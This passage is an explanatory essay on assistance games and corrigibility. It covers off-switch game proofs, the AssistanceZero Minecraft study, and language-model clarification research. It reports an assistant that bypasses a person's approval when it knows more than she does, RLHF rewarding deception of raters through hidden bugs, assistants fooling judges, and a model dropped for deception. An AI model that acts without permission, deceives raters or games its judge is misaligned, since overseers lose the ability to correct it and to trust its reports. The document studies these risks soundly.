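*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, proves that even a machine with no faults may bypass a rational person if it knows something the person doesn't.

In their main example, a person wants to delete files with an assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for either version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

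| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 to her on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. Her average payoff over the four cases is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any question is about modern code, and she refuses on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, and it requires the assistant to act without permission half the time.

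If the person has all the information the machine has, as in the original off-switch game, the machine can always defer to her without making the outcome worse. It never needs to defer if it has all of her information. A machine much more capable than people, with more sensors and a good model of what they want, might be closer to this second case.

Giving the person more information doesn't reliably make the machine defer more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit. When she can see the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the machine send her messages can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which the machine always defers, but almost never does once one more possible message is added. If it can tell her everything it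 has observed, however, it can always defer without loss.

The person with the files has no reason to complain, since the assistant is doing exactly what she would have agreed to beforehand. The example shows that serving someone well is different from leaving the decision to them, although the original theorem made the two look the same. Anyone who wants the assistant to leave decisions to people for its own sake, perhaps because the assistant may have a fault, will have to accept that it serves them somewhat less well.

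A person can also know exactly what she wants and be unable to get it across. This is how Lazarski and Fernández Fisac understood the problem in July 2026, when they called a robot corrigible if people can steer it by what they do. They proved a general limit on what one move can teach a robot that assumes people act alone, like the literal robot in their block-building game. Suppose the move is one of k equally good moves for someone with her goal and one of m for someone with the only other goal. If the robot starts with belief b in her goal, its belief afterwards cannot exceed

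mb / (mb + k(1 − b)),

however rational it assumes her to be. At a starting belief of 1%, m would have to be more than 99 times k before one such move could make her goal the more likely one. Their pragmatic robot escapes this limit by treating her moves as signals. A robot that announced its next block and waited for approval would also escape it in this game, because with only two places to put the block, a refusal would reveal the shape she wanted.

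### Ranking deference above everything else

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) scores deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Its agent has five scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. Their weights differ so much that no gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

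The paper proves that this agent is corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game in which each side sees different things. It extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. If the agent has learned each score with a small error and plans nearly optimally, the probability that it violates one of the safety requirements is bounded.

An agent like this should keep deferring after it has learned all it can about someone, because its deference doesn't depend on having more to learn. That addresses MIRI's objection, but it has drawbacks. In the file example, such an agent would ask about the legacy code too, and the pair would get 1 instead of 1.75. In the car example, it would obey the toddler unless its designers had specified whose instructions count. It also departs from Russell's first principle, under which realising people's preferences is the machine's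 only objective. The proof still assumes that the agent has correctly learned what counts as deferring, although that is much less to learn than everything people care about.

### Proofs about programs

Engineers already prove properties of software, and "provably beneficial" can sound like a claim of that kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains how such proofs might work for AI. Russell also co-wrote this paper, but the guarantee it describes differs from the ones above.

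Guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. If a full proof isn't possible, the verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

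Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this kind of confidence. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

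The specification for the gardening machine might be that it never cuts down a tree without a recorded "yes" from the owner. A verifier could perhaps prove that the program always obeys this. The proof would not show whether the owner understood the question or would be glad afterwards.

Someone has to write the specification, so Midas's problem returns. A rule against harming people needs definitions of harm and of causing it, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise. One of their suggestions is to use many specifications, each with a probability, and to learn them from evidence. This resembles Russell's prior over reward functions and would presumably need the same assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

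The theorems about assistance games have the opposite gap. They apply only to an ideal player that solves the game, not to any particular program. A verifier could help close this gap by checking that a program waits for an answer, since a specification of waiting is far shorter than a specification of everything people want. Carey's small module would be a natural place to start. Even then, the world model would have to cover the ways a machine might get a "yes" by misleading the owner.

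### The assumptions behind "provably"

According to Cheng, Russell argued at Oxford in 2025 that the assistance game makes it possible to derive guarantees that "might someday underpin" provably beneficial AI. This claim is more cautious than the caption on his slides, and it fits the theorems better. The table lists the theorems' assumptions, with a case where each one fails.

| Assumption | Theorem that needs it | A case where it fails |
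|---|---|---|
| The prior gives the person's true reward function a probability above zero | No worse off | The machine considers only the colour of the paperclips |
| The prior's probabilities fit the people the machine serves | No worse off | Twice as many owners love their trees as it assumes |
| The person has one fixed reward function and knows what it is | Both | Maya cannot rank two careers, and Bob's wishes change |
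| The machine's model of how people choose is correct | Both | It takes a procrastinating writer to be indifferent to her paper |
| There is one person, or an agreed way of weighing several | Both | Drivers gain from a road whose fumes harm a valley |
| Doing nothing leaves people as they were | No worse off | The machine is driving on a motorway |
| The machine finds the best policy | Both | The game is too large to solve |
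| The person knows everything relevant that the machine knows | Off switch | Only the assistant can see which code it has |
| The person's errors are rare compared with the machine's doubts | Off switch | A toddler is alone in the car |
| Waiting costs nothing | Off switch | A car has half a second in which to swerve |
| The person's decision is the machine's only source of evidence | Off switch | A month of observation would tell it more than Nadia's answer |

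## Whether such machines can be built

A theorem about a machine that finds the best policy is of limited use if no machine can find one. For years after Stuart Russell and his colleagues defined the assistance game in 2016, researchers could solve only small versions of it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, describes earlier work as having about ten or fewer possible reward functions, small grids, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

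### Why the games stayed small

A machine in an assistance game has to look ahead through what it might learn, as well as through possible positions as a chess program does. If the machine and the person each have ten possible actions, there are 100 combinations at every step and ten billion sequences over five steps. After each sequence, the machine could have different probabilities for what the person wants. A single number can describe those probabilities if there are only two possible goals, but a realistic variety of goals would be too large for the machine to list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac could find an exact solution to their block game because one well-chosen move reveals the goal, but in most tasks the evidence arrives gradually.

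The other obstacle is that, to plan, the machine needs a model of how someone with each possible goal would react to its actions. Earlier researchers mostly used simulated people who planned well or had learned by reinforcement, but real people can behave very differently.

### Building a house from a hidden plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tackled both problems in a version of the building game Minecraft. A player and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the player can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both receive a reward of 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose 1 for each incorrect change.

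The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy towards whatever has earned reward. It failed, partly because of the scoring. An assistant that guesses right 30% of the time averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per block, so early in training it learns to stop building before it has learned to guess better. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. However, the researchers warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

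Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. In an assistance game, what happens next depends partly on the person, and the score depends on a goal the machine can't see. AssistanceZero fills these gaps with a neural network that takes in the history of the game and produces four things:

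- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- a probability for each action the player might take next.

When the algorithm simulates a sequence, it draws the player's actions from the last of these and uses the third to average rewards over the possible houses. If the network assigns a 70% probability to stone in some empty spot, placing stone there is immediately worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40% it is worth −0.2, and the assistant should wait or work elsewhere. The simulator has the house plan during training, so the network can learn to predict houses by comparing its predictions with the real houses, even when the assistant has built nothing. PPO had to learn both prediction and action from the same noisy score.

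Predicting each location separately takes 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. These are enough to calculate the reward for a block because the score is a sum over blocks. Much of what people care about doesn't add up like this. Half a staircase, for instance, is not worth half as much as a whole one, so a machine for other tasks would need a different way to represent goals.

The researchers tested the assistants over 1,000 games with a simulated player, on houses that had not appeared in training.

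| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computing time during the game. A version without memory of earlier steps was useless, which makes sense because most of the evidence about the player's plan is in what they have already done.

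### Choosing a model of the player

An assistant that works well with a simulated player may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper, and compared eight models of the player. Some models chose actions to maximise reward, some imitated the recordings, and some combined imitation with planning. The table shows the share of a house that four of the models finished without help, alongside the figures for real people.

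| Player | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Approximates noisy rationality (PPO) | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The two reward-maximising models built far too fast and predicted people's next actions poorly. Pure imitation predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising players were the worst at helping the other simulated players, and those trained with the combined models were the best.

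Noisy rationality, the assumption behind much of the theory, failed here in a game where people knew exactly what they wanted and had every reason to pursue it. The remedy was encouraging, though, because recordings of 18 sessions, which would amount to a few hours, were enough to build a much better model.

### Sixteen players and a human expert

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times: first for practice, then once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and an experienced Minecraft player. The order of the last four builds varied so that practice would not favour any of them, and nobody told the participants which helper they had.

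Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the human expert 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitating assistant 1.7. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

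The imitating assistant may be an unfairly weak comparison. It began with 10,000 simulated games, but it could learn how to help only from the nine recorded sessions with a human helper, while AssistanceZero could practise helping in simulation as much as it needed. Still, this is one of the method's real advantages, because recordings of expert help are expensive.

The study shows that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant when there are far too many goals to list, but it does not address the main objections to Russell's programme. The researchers gave each player a fixed plan and displayed it on the screen. The house harmed nobody, so the players had no harms to tolerate. They might misplace a block, but they could not regret wanting the house, as a smoker may regret wanting a cigarette. Misplaced blocks were easy to remove, and no player wanted to switch the assistant off.

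### A guaranteed share of the best result

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, proves such a guarantee for a simpler kind of game, in which a person and an assistant play many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes one action. The assistant then responds.

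Suppose Ana wants a different kind of supper each evening, depending on her mood. She leaves a bowl, a plate or a mug on the counter to tell a robot which of many menus to cook. Each menu suits some of her moods, so they need to agree on a menu for each object such that the three menus together suit as many moods as possible. This is manageable with three objects, but with 20 objects and 100 menus there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, ways to assign a menu to each object.

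A simple shortcut is to pick the menu that suits the most moods, then the one that suits the most of the remaining moods, and so on. With three objects, each pick closes at least a third of the remaining gap to the best possible result. After three picks, at most (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the original gap remains, so the pair get at least 70% of the best result. As the number of objects grows, the guaranteed share falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

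Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach the same 63% when the two players have to learn as they go. Ana follows an algorithm that works out a joint plan from her past moods and changes it only rarely. The robot keeps a separate learning program for each object and updates it with the reward it receives when she uses that object. Over T rounds,

total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed plan) − shortfall,

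where the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). It therefore shrinks per round: playing 10,000 times as many rounds divides it by about 10. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets Ana announce each new plan through a sequence of objects, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, and the same increase in rounds divides it by about 100.

No efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee a larger share. Choosing Ana's menus is a version of a known problem, in which a fixed number of sets must cover as many items as possible. The computer scientist Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, on that problem in general is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. An efficient algorithm that did better in every assistance game would solve those problems too. The 63% limits what can be guaranteed in the hardest games,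 and a pair may do much better in an ordinary one.

The guarantee also depends on demanding conditions for both players. The person has to follow the prescribed algorithm, which few people would do in everyday life. The robot has to see the reward after each round, but Russell's critics say a machine cannot read from behaviour how well an outcome suited someone. The running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the method could not handle 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. If an opponent could choose each preference after seeing how the pair had played, then in some games with three preferences and two signals the pair would fall short of the best fixed plan by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they practised. The guarantee also does not cover people who change their minds because of what a machine does, as Bob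 did about conspiracy theories, though they are not opponents of this kind.

### Ratings and hidden goals

Developers build today's leading models differently. They first train a model to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Finally, they use RLHF and related methods to train it to produce answers that score higher. These scores come from human raters, other models, and automatic checks such as running a program's tests.

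Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF gives models an incentive to deceive, because raters can reward only what they notice. If a model writes a program with a hidden bug and describes the program confidently, a rater who misses the bug may prefer that answer to an honest one that admits a problem. They also argue that rating one answer at a time discourages questions, since a question rarely looks as good as a finished answer. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them.

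In one proposal for language models, researchers would collect a large set of written task descriptions. One model would play a person who wants one of those tasks done, and the assistant would have to find out which one through conversation. Another model that had read the description would then judge whether the assistant had done the task. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score from the judge or the tests.

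This removes the incentive to fool the user during training, but an assistant could still gain by fooling the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that there would be "less incentive for deception" with a judge as powerful as the assistant. In Minecraft nobody could fool the judge, because a program compared the house with the plan, but few things people want come with such a plan. The written descriptions would also leave things out, as Midas's wish did. If none of them mentioned that the user dislikes being flattered, nothing in training would give the assistant a reason to find out.

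The Minecraft experiments also do not show that assistance games beat RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with imitation and left out full RLHF because it does not fit the game easily. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

Some developers now describe their aims in terms closer to Russell's. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version, which OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should serve what people value and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of what that is. An instruction is then evidence about a goal rather than the goal itself, much as in Russell's account. But the document also places firm limits on models and requires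 them to accept human oversight, whereas Russell hoped that deference would follow from uncertainty. And a written description of good behaviour does not make a model track probabilities over what its user wants, so the theorems on benefit and deference do not apply to that model.

### Assistance games in conversation

Several groups have since tried parts of this sketch. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small language models as assistants in conversations with simulated users. The judges knew what the user wanted, but the assistant did not. In one version, the researchers told a language model to play the user. In another, they first trained the simulated user on real people's messages to chatbots.

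Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's average score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people worked on pieces of writing with pairs of assistants, they preferred this one to the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user did not help, but enlarging the simulated user trained on real messages did.

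Laidlaw and colleagues had mentioned training the simulated person on real conversations as a possible extra. These results suggest that it is essential, just as the recordings were essential in Minecraft. They also show misspecification in language models. The assistant was becoming much more helpful by its own measure, and only a test with real people revealed that it wasn't. That test also has a weakness, because the participants chose the answer they liked better, which can reward an answer that only looks good.

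*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses when an assistant should ask the user a question. It adapts the assistance game to conversation, where existing methods for solving the game do not work. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to suggest a few things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. The gardening machine made the same calculation about the pear tree, but here a language model supplies the possibilities and the numbers.

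On household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples. A model trained specially for these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also asked fewer questions in a test where users could correct a bad answer afterwards, since corrections also provide information. But it looks only one question ahead, and nobody has tried it with real users. The same language model suggests the meanings, predicts the answers and estimates how good the results would be, so if it overlooks something people care about, the other steps are unlikely to catch it.

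*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to ask people what they want. The researchers removed some details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it could ask nothing, the share stayed at about 14%, so the model had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess. In a study with 76 people who were trying to reproduce a picture, the trained assistant got closer to the picture with fewer questions and in less time.

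In simulations where the model could decide when to stop, it tended to ask too few questions and recovered less. Like the Minecraft players, the people in the study received their goal from the researchers, so the questions helped them describe a picture but not decide what they wanted.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant trained to write only the next stretch of text that a language model can predict with high confidence, such as routine code, and to leave the rest to the person. This is meant to bring people quickly to a point where they have many choices. The method doesn't require inferring what the person wants, and it leaves important decisions to them. It is less useful when someone needs help with the unpredictable part, and it would speed up routine work on a harmful project as readily as on a good one.

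### What today's failures can show

Current models have trouble finding out what people want. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests from simulated users. One user said "I need something to keep him busy" and wanted a toy excavator for a small child. When the models stopped asking questions and were ready to act, they ranked 15 possible tasks. They put the right one first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in programming. Random guessing would give about 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models typically stopped after one or two turns. The researchers ran the models with little or no reasoning, and stronger models have come out since.

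This fits the argument that rating single answers discourages questions. But the experiment did not vary how the models were trained, so it can't show that ratings cause the problem. Dai and colleagues also improved a small model by training it on conversations of this kind, which suggests that developers could partly correct the problem without adopting the rest of Russell's programme.

The same caution applies to more serious failures, such as the deception that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI didn't build that model to solve an assistance game, so its behaviour cannot refute theorems about machines that do. It doesn't confirm Russell's proposal either, because the deception could have come from imitating people, which he warned about in 2026, or from careless scoring. A model trained in an assistance game with a poor judge might learn to deceive too.

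A fairer test would train two copies of one model with equal amounts of data and computing, one on ratings and the other in an assistance game. Both would then help people with goals that neither was trained on. The people would need to bring their own goals, including some they were unsure about or might come to regret, and the researchers would have to ask them again months later whether the help had been worthwhile.
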